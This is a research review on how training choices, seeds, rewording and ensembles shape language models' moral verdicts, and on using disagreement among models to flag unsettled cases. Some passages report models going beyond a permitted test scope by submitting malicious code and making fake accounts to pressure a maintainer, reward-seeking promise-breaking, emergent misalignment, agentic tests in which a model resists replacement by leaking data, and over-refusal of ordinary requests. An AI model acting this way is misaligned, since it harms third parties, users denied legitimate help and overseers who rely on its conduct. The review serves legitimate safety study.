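The experiment should also repeat some runs with the same seed. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice on their own hardware, using its original seed, and the new models were barely more similar to the original than a model trained with a different seed was. So the seed does not determine the verdicts either, unless engineers make the arithmetic reproducible, as the makers of Open-1B did.

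### Different recipes

Moral foundations theory holds that people's moral judgments draw on a few basic concerns, such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from different companies weighted these concerns differently. Most gave more weight than a sample of American adults did to the concerns that liberals tend to emphasize, and the more capable models were further from the American average. The study used few questions, so its findings are tentative, but they are evidence against the idea that models converge on what most people think as they become more capable.

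Comparing finished models cannot show which part of their training makes them differ. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled comparison in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*. They took survey questions that two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, mostly answer differently, and mixed the two groups' answers in eleven proportions. They then trained three models on each mixture using five different combinations of supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

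On questions covered in training, the models became more one-sided than their data. If 70% of the examples took one party's side, the trained model typically took it more than 70% of the time. The size of this exaggeration depended more on how a model was trained than on which model was used. It was smallest when preference tuning came before reinforcement learning and much larger when the order was reversed. On questions outside the training data, the models leaned the same way but less strongly.

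A model's earlier training also mattered. Further supervised fine-tuning on an even mixture rebalanced a model that already favoured one party, but preference tuning on the same mixture barely changed it. *Value Drifts* (2025) likewise finds that supervised fine-tuning sets most of the values a model expresses and that later preference tuning usually changes them little. It attributes this to the usual preference data, in which the better and worse answers express much the same values. When the researchers made the two answers differ sharply in values, preference tuning did override the values set by supervised fine-tuning.

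These are mostly political and social opinions, and a survey question is simpler than a moral case with competing claims. But the effects are fairly regular, so a developer could learn to predict them. A developer who changes the seed has no similar pattern for predicting which verdicts will change.

### Different wordings

Rewording a question tests a single learned function, so it can reveal instability that differences in random seeds don't cause. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models on nearly 30,000 altered versions of 2,939 accounts of personal conflicts, taken from an online forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always repeated their verdict when they received the same text again, while DeepSeek V3 varied more.

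All four models were more likely to change their verdict on an altered version of a case if their verdicts on the original had been inconsistent. The correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.49, so this inconsistency accounts for at most about a quarter of the variation in whether verdicts changed. A model can therefore give the same verdict every time on one description of a case and a different verdict on another.

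Models can change their moral judgments in response to details that clearly should not matter. Zhang (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, added emotional pictures and stories that had no bearing on the case, and moral judgments shifted by more than 30% even where the right answer was plain. Psychologists have found that smells and background noise can affect people's moral judgments too. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, told nine models that experts or most people favoured the other answer, without giving any reason. The strongest form of this pressure reversed about 37% of moral answers on average. Misleading pressure flipped between about 10% and 68% of the answers that had matched the benchmark's label, depending on the model.

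These studies mostly used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be more consistent. Still, the flips are large enough to complicate any comparison between seeds. If a sad story placed before the question can make a model give the stolen book to the friend, two models that disagree may agree when the question is reworded.

### Shared moral concepts

The evidence for convergence comes mainly from what models share before anyone trains them to be assistants. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, got moral labels from four models that had only been pretrained, without showing them any human labels. Their method starts with random labels on a few cases, then searches for a full set of labels in which the model can predict each label from the others and no two contradict each other.

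The labels matched people's judgments at least 81% of the time on a sample of Delphi's training data. On everyday cases from ETHICS, another set of moral test questions, the weaker of two models that the study singles out matched them 86% of the time, and the other 96%. Both models reached only 60% on questions about which of two outcomes is more pleasant. These models came from three developers, and nobody told them which answers to give. So ordinary writing seems to contain a pattern of everyday moral judgment that different networks pick up, as Jackson, Pettit and Smith would largely expect.

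Two models that each agree with people on 81% of cases, and so miss 19%, could still differ from each other on as many as 38%, by a bound that Marx and colleagues proved. ETHICS also excludes cases on which its human raters disagreed, so success on it is weak evidence of how models handle hard or unfamiliar ones. Both collections had been public for years, so the models may have seen some of the cases in pretraining.

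In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained simple classifiers on a model's internal numerical values to find a direction for each of six moral concerns, such as care or authority. The similarity of two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are unrelated. The moral concerns had an average similarity of about 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts, so the model represents the concerns as distinct but linked. The arrangement was much the same across three models, which covered two designs and two sizes of one design. However, all three came from one laboratory, Ai2, which trained them on comparable text, so the shared data could explain their similarity.

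In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) studied 14 models from three families and found ten attention heads in each that strongly affected moral answers. Attention heads are components that carry information forward from earlier words. Switching off these ten heads removed 37% to 39% of the difference between the models' responses to acceptable and unacceptable ETHICS scenarios, while switching off ten random heads removed 1% to 3%. But the same heads had just as much effect when the task was to judge whether something was rude or unwise. The models share a general mechanism for evaluation that could support almost any moral outlook.

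### Whether shared structure implies shared verdicts

Two models can have the same moral concepts and still weigh them differently. One of Reblitz-Richardson's dilemmas concerns a nurse who gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller, because following protocol would mean hours more agony. Suppose two models both score the act +1 on care and −1 on authority. The first gives care a weight of 0.6 and authority 0.4, so its total is +0.2 and it approves of the act. The second reverses the weights, so its total is −0.2 and it condemns the nurse.

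The two models agree whenever care and authority support the same judgment or only one of them is present, so a test made up of such cases cannot distinguish the models. The promise example showed the same problem with simpler features. Reblitz-Richardson's results are consistent with this. The direction for a dilemma lay partly between the directions for its two concerns, but most of it was specific to the conflict, and Reblitz-Richardson interprets it as representing the tension and "not a pre-resolved judgment".

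There is also some direct evidence that models with similar internal representations can give different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues found that their models' representations of grammar and meaning stayed similar across seeds, yet agreement between the models' answers was only about 0.5 (kappa). Nobody has made the same comparison for moral concepts. But shared concepts do make one kind of failure less likely, because a model that represents ownership and theft separately from lending could at least learn the right rule about the stolen book from a few examples.

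### Narrow training with broad effects

Shared concepts may also explain why a small amount of training can change a model's behavior in areas the training did not cover. Researchers call this emergent misalignment when the change is for the worse. In the best-known case, models trained to write insecure code also gave harmful advice about unrelated matters. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which models that learned to cheat on their training tasks also behaved worse on prompts unlike those tasks.

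The spread can happen with respectable values. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained models to favour one side of a cultural difference, such as individualism over collectivism. The training used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, none of them about work or family. The models soon chose the favoured side on nearly all unseen questions, including those about work and family, and increasingly took that side when answering in their own words. This happened for both sides of all six cultural differences in the study.

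So models' verdicts on new cases are not necessarily haphazard. In these experiments the models generalized broadly and in a consistent direction, and Dierking and colleagues think the models had learned the underlying value. That is somewhat reassuring for a developer who wants to teach respect for ownership, but it is hard to know in advance which value a set of examples will teach. For example, someone who trains a model on insecure code may intend to teach only a style of programming, but the model may learn a broader value.

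As training strengthened the models' preference for one side, they also became worse at arguing for the other on request, mostly because they could no longer identify which answer supported it. Extra training on recognizing both sides restored much of this ability without greatly changing the models' own preferences. This matters for moral judgment because a judge needs to recognize the case for the friend to be in a good position to decide for the library.

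### Stated verdicts and conduct

The evidence so far has mostly concerned what models say about a case, which can differ from what they do. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the hacking ability of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5, with internet access and without the usual safeguards against cyberattacks. The model was supposed to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it went beyond the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm resulted.

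Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often attacked even when, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

Training seems to have shaped the model's answers to moral questions more than its behaviour in the middle of a task. It seems less likely that the model had acceptable values but was wrong about the facts. During the task, it often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but its reasons for believing this were invalid, and a simple factual mistake would not explain why it gave a different answer when the researchers asked it directly.

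A collection of moral verdicts cannot detect this form of underspecification. Two models might give identical answers to every question in Delphi's test set, yet only one might attack the software project. People also do things they call wrong, but we usually judge their character by what they do. A test of moral competence for models would also have to judge actions, by putting models in situations where the wrong act helps with the task.

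The cause of the gap remains unclear. After examining Mythos 5's part in a separate incident, Anthropic reported that the model did unusually badly on tests for recklessness and biased reasoning. It could not find a single root cause in the model's training. Anthropic also found that biased reasoning had declined across its released models over time.

### What reinforcement learning selects for

Reinforcement learning is one possible source of such behaviour, because it rewards whatever a grader scores highly. Højmark and colleagues studied how it affects promise-keeping. A model might keep promises because its developers want it to, or because it expects the grader to reward it, and the two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards keeping promises. In the two-weight model of promises and harm, one more labelled example resolved the ambiguity. More examples may not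 resolve it here, because a model that correctly anticipates the grader will give the rewarded answer to each of them.

To separate the two, the researchers taught copies of the model different things about its grader. They took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned one copy of each on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another copy on documents in which the reverse is true. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

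| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Further reinforcement learning thus made promise-keeping depend much more on what the model thought would earn reward. This is strong evidence about these versions of o3, since the two copies differed only in the documents they had read, but the effect may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3 before and after its reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. The two training runs differ in too many ways to say why.

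A trait can also spread without earning any reward itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In its simplest form, the change in how common a trait is equals

Cov(*w*, *z*) / average *w*,

where *z* is 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if not, and *w* is how much training multiplies the frequency of that answer. Suppose half of a model's answers complete a task, and 60% of those break a promise along the way, compared with 40% of the answers that fail. Half of all answers then break a promise. If one round of training doubles the weight of the successful answers, the share that break a promise rises from 50% to about 53%, although the grader never looked at promises. The researchers simulated this with a very simple model that chooses from a fixed list of actions. Traits correlated with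 reward became more common, traits that went with low reward became rarer, and the equation tracked both changes closely.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, gives a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait spread. Variety in training may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to argue that more variety makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

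Training on varied tasks can make reward-seeking overtake a narrower habit, even if reward-seeking starts out thousands of times rarer. Suppose training consists of 100 updates spread evenly over ten kinds of task, and each update multiplies the odds of any habit that helps with it by 1.1. A habit that helps with only one kind of task is reinforced ten times, so its odds grow about 2.6 times. Reward-seeking helps with all ten kinds and is reinforced 100 times, so its odds grow nearly 14,000 times. If all 100 updates came from the one kind of task the narrow habit helps with, the odds of both would grow equally and reward-seeking would remain the rarer of the two.

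Developers usually add variety to make a model generalize better, but this might encourage reward-seeking. Models trained from different seeds could then agree more often on new moral cases because each had learned to anticipate the same grader, and their agreement would not be evidence that they cared who owned the book.

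## Whether disagreement among models marks undetermined moral cases

Disagreement between models could be more informative than agreement, which may only mean that the models learned to anticipate the same grader. If equally good models disagree about the stolen book, the training data may not have settled the case, or there may be no determinate moral answer. A developer who could detect such cases could send them to a person and let the system answer the rest.

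### How an ensemble abstains

An ensemble is a group of models that a developer trains for the same task and consults together. The developer trains *m* models, often changing only the seed, and asks each for a score on a new case, such as the probability that the act is wrong. The next step is to compute the mean score and the spread, usually as a standard deviation:

spread = √[(1/*m*) · Σ (*fᵢ*(*x*) − mean)²].

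If the spread is below a threshold that the developer has chosen, the ensemble gives the verdict that the mean supports. Otherwise it abstains, either by withholding a verdict or by passing the case to a person. Ley and colleagues mention an existing version of this idea, the selective ensembles of Emily Black and others.

The three models of promises and harm that started from different weights all scored a harmful broken promise at 1, so the spread is 0 and the ensemble classifies the act as wrong. They scored a harmless broken promise at 0.5, 1 and 0, a spread of about 0.41. This exceeds the threshold of 0.2, so the ensemble abstains.

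Small ensembles measure disagreement unreliably. Suppose 30% of seeds would produce a model that differs from the majority on some case. Five models will still all agree with probability 0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵, or about 17%. If only 10% of seeds would produce such a model, there is still about a 41% chance that five models will not all agree. A larger ensemble reduces both problems, but each new member requires another training run.

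### Three causes of spread

Models can disagree about a case because the data don't cover it, as with the harmless broken promise. They can also disagree because people do, which gives similar cases conflicting labels. Or morality itself may not determine an answer. If you can save only one of two drowning strangers, and nothing distinguishes their claims, perhaps neither choice is the right one. Philosophers dispute how common such cases are.

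The remedy for disagreement among models depends on its cause. If the data don't cover a case, a developer can add more labels. If people disagree about the case, the developer needs a fair way to settle the disagreement or an answer that presents both sides. If morality leaves the case open, the correct answer is that either choice is permissible.

Statistics can help to separate the first two causes. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, measures them with different signals, using disagreement within an ensemble for what the models have not learned and variation between human annotators for inconsistency in people's preferences. The underlying arithmetic is simple. If member *i* gives probability *pᵢ* that an act is wrong, and *p̄* is the mean, then

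*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) = average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) + variance of the *pᵢ*.

The left side is the ensemble's total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the uncertainty within each member, and the second is the disagreement between members.

| Probabilities from the members | Total | Within members | Between members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half give 0, half give 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| All give 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

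Models that learn from evenly split labels will tend towards the second row, since predicting 0.5 minimizes their loss. A developer who looks only at the spread between members would therefore miss some of the cases that divide people most.

No term in this equation represents moral indeterminacy. If labellers recognize that the drowning strangers have equal claims and mark both rescues as permissible, every model may learn to predict that answer with certainty. The models may instead all learn to choose the stranger mentioned first in the description, if the labellers always do so.

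Collecting labels for the disputed case is a reasonable way to test whether the models disagree only because the training data did not cover it. If people agree about the case, training on the new labels should remove the disagreement. If people are divided, the models should converge on intermediate probabilities. But no number of labels will show whether the question that divides people has a right answer, because deciding that takes moral argument.

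### How the recipe sets the spread

The model with two weights makes it possible to calculate the spread exactly. Its score for a harmless broken promise is (1 + *d*)/2, where *d* is the difference between the starting weights. Suppose the programmer draws these weights independently from a distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation *s*. The variance of *d* is then 2*s*². Halving *d* divides its standard deviation by two, so the score has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of

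√2 · *s*/2 = *s*/√2.

The spread is about 0.71 when *s* is 1 and about 0.07 when *s* is 0.1. With a threshold of 0.2, a large ensemble will abstain when *s* is above roughly 0.28 and give a verdict when *s* is below that. When *s* is 0, every member starts from the same weights and returns exactly 0.5. The training data are the same for every value of *s* and contain nothing about harmless broken promises.

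The members can also all agree with high confidence. If the starting weights average 0.9 for the promise and 0 for the harm, and *s* is 0.01, the scores cluster around 0.95 with a spread of about 0.007. Every member then classifies the harmless broken promise as wrong, although the data still don't determine whether it is wrong.

Some novel cases get the same score from every member, whatever the starting weights are. Suppose the two features count broken promises and people harmed, instead of only recording whether there were any. A case with ten of each scores 10*w*₁ + 10*w*₂, which is always 10 because training makes the weights add up to 1. Nothing in the data shows that wrongness adds up in this way. That assumption is built into the architecture all the members share, so changing the seed would not expose it.

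Agreement within an ensemble is therefore weak evidence that a moral case is settled. Disagreement also doesn't show that a case is morally open, since a single label for the harmless broken promise would end the models' disagreement about it. The same could be true of the stolen book, on which most people would probably agree.

### Twelve models and a written spec

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used disagreement among models to look for faults in written guidance. They started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write requests that forced a choice between the values in each pair. One request was about whether an internet company should charge poor rural communities less than wealthy cities. Claude Opus 4 argued for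 fairness, while GPT-4.1 stressed profitability.

The study gave more than 300,000 such scenarios to twelve models, five each from Anthropic and OpenAI and one each from Google and xAI. Claude 4 Opus then wrote a scale for each scenario, from 0 for an answer that strongly opposes a value to 6 for one that strongly favours it, and a model rated each answer on that scale. The study measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the twelve ratings, using whichever of the two values divided the models more. A standard deviation of 1.5 guarantees that at least two models are at least three points apart. At least one pair of models differed significantly in over 220,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged substantially in more than 70,000.

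Zhang and colleagues then checked the five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published model spec, using a majority vote of three judge models. All five models broke or possibly broke the spec in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios and in 5.1% of those on which they disagreed strongly. The rate rose from 0.7% at the lowest level of disagreement to 9.7% at the highest.

When models' answers vary widely, a clear spec would likely permit at least one of them. If every answer violates the spec, Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the spec is at fault. They found some contradictions. For example, the spec requires models to assume that users mean well, but also restricts risky information. When a risky request could serve legitimate research, a model breaks one of these principles whether it answers or refuses.

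The increase is large, but it may be partly due to each model failing more often on the disputed scenarios, which alone would produce some joint failures. Each model probably did fail more often on them, since at least one OpenAI model failed in 23.9% of the random scenarios and in 82.1% of those with strong disagreement among these models. Even at the highest level of disagreement, about 90% of scenarios were not joint failures by majority vote. Disagreement is a good way to choose cases, which a person must then examine.

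The three judges also disagreed often, with a Fleiss' kappa (which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two judges) of only 0.42. In one case, a user asked for a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust to be rewritten in slang and emojis, and the model declined. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged that the refusal complied with the spec, because the spec lets a model push back politely when a request runs against the user's interests. Claude 4 Sonnet judged that it broke the spec, because the spec allows users to have their own material transformed. Like Hart's rule about vehicles in the park, the spec did not settle how it should be applied.

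We cannot tell from these results how much any one training recipe leaves undetermined, because the twelve models differ in data, size and design as well as seed. In a summary of the study, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that causes other than the spec probably contributed to the disagreement. They also note that the values came from conversations with Claude, that models wrote the scenarios, and that Claude models did most of the rating.

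Some of the splits reflect misbehavior by the models rather than a hard moral question. When an undecided voter asked for one-sided reasons to support a particular candidate, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 named different candidates. Zhang and colleagues count such answers as misalignment. Conversely, all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues consider this a breach of the spec's instruction to present views from across the spectrum of opinion, but a search for disagreement alone would miss it because the models all agreed.

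### Errors that models share

Comparing models exposes a mistake only if some of them avoid it. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models and found that they often make the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when their designs and makers differed. Comparing models may therefore become less effective at finding the remaining mistakes as models improve.

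Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated how much evidence a panel of model judges provides when it decides which of two answers is better. If the average correlation between the judges' errors is ρ, then *n* judges carry about as much information as

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

independent ones. A panel of ten judges had a correlation of 0.21 and so counted as about 3.5. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right in 91% to 93% of comparisons, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By this formula, the three counted as 1.4 judges.

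Retraining with another seed added little independent evidence. Two judges that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models, and adding the second one raised the panel's effective size by only 0.11. Models that differ only in seed are suitable for measuring what a training recipe leaves undetermined, but they are poor at catching mistakes caused by the rest of the recipe, which they share. Hossain and colleagues got much more independent evidence by mixing leading models with weaker open ones, although on one test the three leading models voted more accurately than the mixed panel.

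Even when the errors of any two models have a low correlation, all the models can fail on the same question. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and on any question either all three are wrong or exactly one is, with the four possibilities equally likely. Any two models then have uncorrelated errors, yet all three fail together 25% of the time. If instead either none or exactly two are wrong, again with four equally likely possibilities, the errors of any two are still uncorrelated, but all three never fail together.

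Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that correlations between pairs of models cannot determine how often all the models fail together. In a test of 67 models on mathematics problems, all 67 were wrong on 5.2% of the problems, while a statistical model fitted to every pair's errors predicted 2.3%. The result rests on only 17 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found shared mistakes in law, a field closer to ethics. The models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4%.

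All these studies rely on an answer key, and some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the key. This is a particular concern for models that are right more than 90% of the time, because a few bad labels could account for much of their apparent error. Researchers can recheck a mathematics problem, but if every model disagrees with the people who wrote the key about a new moral case, it may be unclear which side is wrong.

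### Ensembles of reward models

Developers already use ensembles in reinforcement learning, where a reward model scores a language model's answers by how likely people are to prefer them. If the reward model has a flaw, the language model can learn to exploit it, so developers may combine several reward models in the hope that their flaws differ.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, combined five pretraining seeds with five fine-tuning seeds to train 25 reward models for each of three tasks at each of three sizes. Within each group of 25, the models were almost equally accurate on held-out data. But when used to pick the best of 16 new answers, two models with different pretraining seeds chose different answers more than half the time on the two tasks based on human preferences. Models that shared a pretraining seed scored one another's choices too highly,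 which fits the evidence that repeating only the later stages of training understates disagreement.

Ensembles did help. In one summarization test, a larger reward model scored the chosen summary higher than one from the original language model 85.3% of the time when an average single reward model made the choice. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed, and 90% for one whose members differed in pretraining seed.

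Shared flaws survived, however. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a language model to satisfy an ensemble that rated helpfulness, about half its answers became lists. In the preference data, lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers. They explain that ensembles can measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but understate it far from the training data, where the members may all extrapolate in the same wrong way. The case of ten broken promises is a small example of this.

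Developers can also lower the score of an answer that divides the ensemble, which is milder than abstaining. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several common ways of combining scores are limits or approximations of one formula:

combined score = −β · ln(average of e^(−*r*/β)),

where *r* is a member's score and β sets the degree of caution. A very large β gives the mean, and a β close to zero gives the lowest score. If the members give 1, 0.5 and 0, the mean is 0.5 and the lowest score is 0, while a β of 1 gives about 0.42. But if every member wrongly gives 1, the result is 1 however cautious the developer is.

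Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that without further assumptions, no calculation based only on the judges' scores can reveal an error that all the judges share. Suppose three judges score an answer at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. If the answer deserves 0.8, their errors are small. If it deserves 0.3, they have all overrated it by about 0.5. The scores and their spread are the same either way, so distinguishing the two cases requires an outside check.

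The outside check can be wrong too, and Afrin and Shihab show that random mistakes in it look exactly like an error shared by all the judges. A second check can solve this if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. In ethics, both checks would usually be human verdicts, and people brought up in the same society may share a moral error.

### Whether models split where people split

Disagreement among models might be a useful warning that a case is undetermined, even if it cannot prove it. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) give the best evidence for this in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. In tasks drawn from 14 political science studies, 13 language models, three doctoral students and 165 crowd workers classified texts under the same written instructions. The models disagreed more on texts that divided the students. Clarifying a vague set of instructions raised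 agreement among people and between people and models. Nakamura and colleagues recommend using disagreement between models to decide which texts a person should review.

Their result is encouraging, but an ambiguous text differs from an undetermined moral question. A researcher can clear up an ambiguous instruction by deciding what it should mean, but clearing up a moral principle that way requires taking a side on the disputed cases. Evidence from closer to ethics is also somewhat positive. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) found that models were less certain on questions where human annotators agreed less. For most of the models, the most common mismatch was the model answering "hard to say" when an annotator took a side.

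Models have matched human disagreement on moral dilemmas poorly. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) used 1,618 personal dilemmas from an online forum to compare the share of people who found each act acceptable with the share of a model's answers that did. The shares were close when people nearly agreed, but when people were almost evenly split, they differed by about 0.34 for GPT models and 0.3 for a panel of different models. If half of the commenters thought an act acceptable, a typical panel might divide 80 to 20. The models often settled on one verdict, usually that the act was acceptable.

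These findings are compatible. Suppose a panel of models splits 99 to 1 on cases where people agree and 80 to 20 on cases where people are evenly divided. It ranks the cases correctly but makes the second kind look much more settled than it is. A developer could correct for this by using human judgments on similar cases to choose the disagreement threshold, but that threshold might not suit a new kind of case.

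Some training methods may make the problem worse. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) found that models trained to reason by being rewarded for checkable answers were worse at predicting human disagreement when it was high. They did better when asked for the majority's answer than for the proportion of annotators who gave each answer. This is plausible because such training rewards a model for reaching a single correct answer.

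Disagreement among models could also show developers which cases would benefit most from new labels. The evidence for this is mixed. Afrin and Shihab cite an earlier study by Gleave and Irving in which choosing examples by ensemble disagreement worked no better than choosing them at random. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, Gleave and Irving suspected that their models were too alike because they shared a pretrained base.

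### When the system declines to answer

Abstaining is worthwhile when a wrong verdict would do more damage than no verdict. If a wrong verdict is ten times as bad as no verdict, the system should abstain whenever its chance of error is above 10%. But the spread of the models' verdicts does not measure the chance of error, because it does not show mistakes that all the models share. Somebody also has to judge how bad each outcome would be.

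Unnecessary refusals are a problem too. In Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, Claude models declined potentially problematic requests up to seven times as often as other models. Some models refused to provide a study plan for synthetic biology, and others refused ordinary programming help because the Rust language labels one of its standard features "unsafe". A person with an urgent moral problem may likewise not be helped by being told that the question is difficult.

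Passing cases to human reviewers is expensive, and the reviewers will also disagree with one another. If a system received a million moral questions a day and abstained on 5% of them, it would send 50,000 to reviewers. If each reviewer decided 100 cases a day, this would take 500 reviewers, who would have only a few minutes for each case.

When a user asks for advice, it is often better to give the considerations on both sides and let the user decide, since they usually have to anyway. This works less well when the user has a stake in the outcome. For example, if the user is the friend who stole the book and asks whether to keep it, leaving the decision to them works in their favour.

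In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) object to systems such as Delphi partly because people form their ethics through debate and dissent, which an average of existing opinions cannot replace. They also ask who would be responsible for a machine's moral verdicts. Abstention partly meets these objections, because it returns the cases on which the models disagree to people who can debate them and take responsibility. But if nearly everyone whose writing went into the training data accepted an unjust custom, the models would probably all endorse it, and no reviewer would see the case.

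Some decisions have to be made whether or not the system gives a verdict. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked people and models to choose which of two patients should receive a single kidney. When they could also choose to flip a coin, people did so fairly often and the models very rarely. The researchers also tried replacing the coin flip with statements that both patients deserved the kidney, that neither did, that the patients were too similar, or that more information was needed. The models seldom chose any of these. The statements express quite different reasons for hesitating, which can require different responses, such as an inquiry when information is missing or perhaps a lottery when the claims are equal.

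Dickerson and colleagues then fine-tuned four smaller models on 3,960 human decisions. The models began to give indecisive answers, but often not when people did: over 60% of these answers were in cases where the person had made a choice, and the models gave a decisive answer in more than 75% of the cases where the person had hesitated. Part of this mismatch is unavoidable, because people differ in which patients they hesitate over.

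When a system abstains, its developer still has to choose what happens next, and needs a moral reason for that choice. If the system declines to choose which patient gets a kidney, a coin flip would give the patients equal chances, which is fair only if their claims are about equal. A rule that favours whoever has waited longer makes waiting time decisive. If nobody acts, the kidney may go to waste. In the case of the stolen book, the book stays with whoever has it while the system abstains.

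## Whether stated reasons can steer how moral training generalizes

A developer can try to change the training so that it settles the case of the stolen book, instead of letting the system abstain. One way is to teach the model the reasons behind its examples. A child told "give it back, because it belongs to her" learns more than one told only "give it back", because the reason still helps when the lender turns out to be a thief. Several AI companies have tried training models on reasons as well as examples, and in 2026 researchers measured how much difference this makes.

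### One set of examples, two explanations

Li and colleagues demonstrated the idea with conversations in which an assistant expresses preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. These preferences could reflect a general liking for affordable things, a general liking for American things, or no wider value at all. Like the cases about borrowed books, the examples don't determine what the model should do in other situations.

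The researchers wrote two model specs, one explaining the cheese preferences by the value of affordability and the other by pro-American values. They generated a varied collection of documents about each spec and midtrained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B, a small pretrained model from Meta, on each collection. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese. They call this method model spec midtraining. The first model then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The researchers repeated the training with four seeds, so the result is unlikely to be an accident of one run.

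The two-weight model suggests how this could work, since its starting weights determined whether it learned to condemn broken promises or harm. Midtraining may similarly give a network starting weights from which the intended value is the easiest to learn. The developer would then choose the starting point deliberately instead of leaving it to the random seed.

There is a less interesting explanation, which is that documents praising affordability simply make a model like cheap things, whatever examples come later. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tried to separate the two by repeating the cheese experiment on six models. They measured how strongly each model showed the value after both kinds of training, after one kind, and after neither, and calculated

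both − examples only − documents only + neither.

Suppose a model picks the affordable option 50% of the time with neither kind of training, 55% with the examples alone and 60% with the documents alone. If the two effects add up, a model trained on both should pick it 65% of the time. If it does so 75% of the time, the extra 10 points mean the documents changed what the model learned from the examples.

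Across six models and two values, the extra effect was clearly positive in six of the twelve comparisons, marginal in one and not detectable in five. Llama showed a strong effect for the pro-American documents and none for the affordability documents. Baines and colleagues had to reconstruct some of the data and used only one seed for each model, so some of the inconsistency may come from their version of the experiment. But the original result evidently does not carry over to every model, and a developer could not assume that a model will absorb a clear explanation.

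### From conversations to conduct

Li and colleagues also used the method on a more serious problem, agentic misalignment, in which a model working on its own acts unethically to protect itself or its goals. In the test, the model handles email for a fictional company and discovers that the company may replace it. It could prevent this by leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger.

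The spec for this experiment explained why the fear of being shut down can distort judgment, and why a model with little information about its situation should distrust the thought that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were short conversations that followed the spec, with no tools or emails, so the test was very different from the training.

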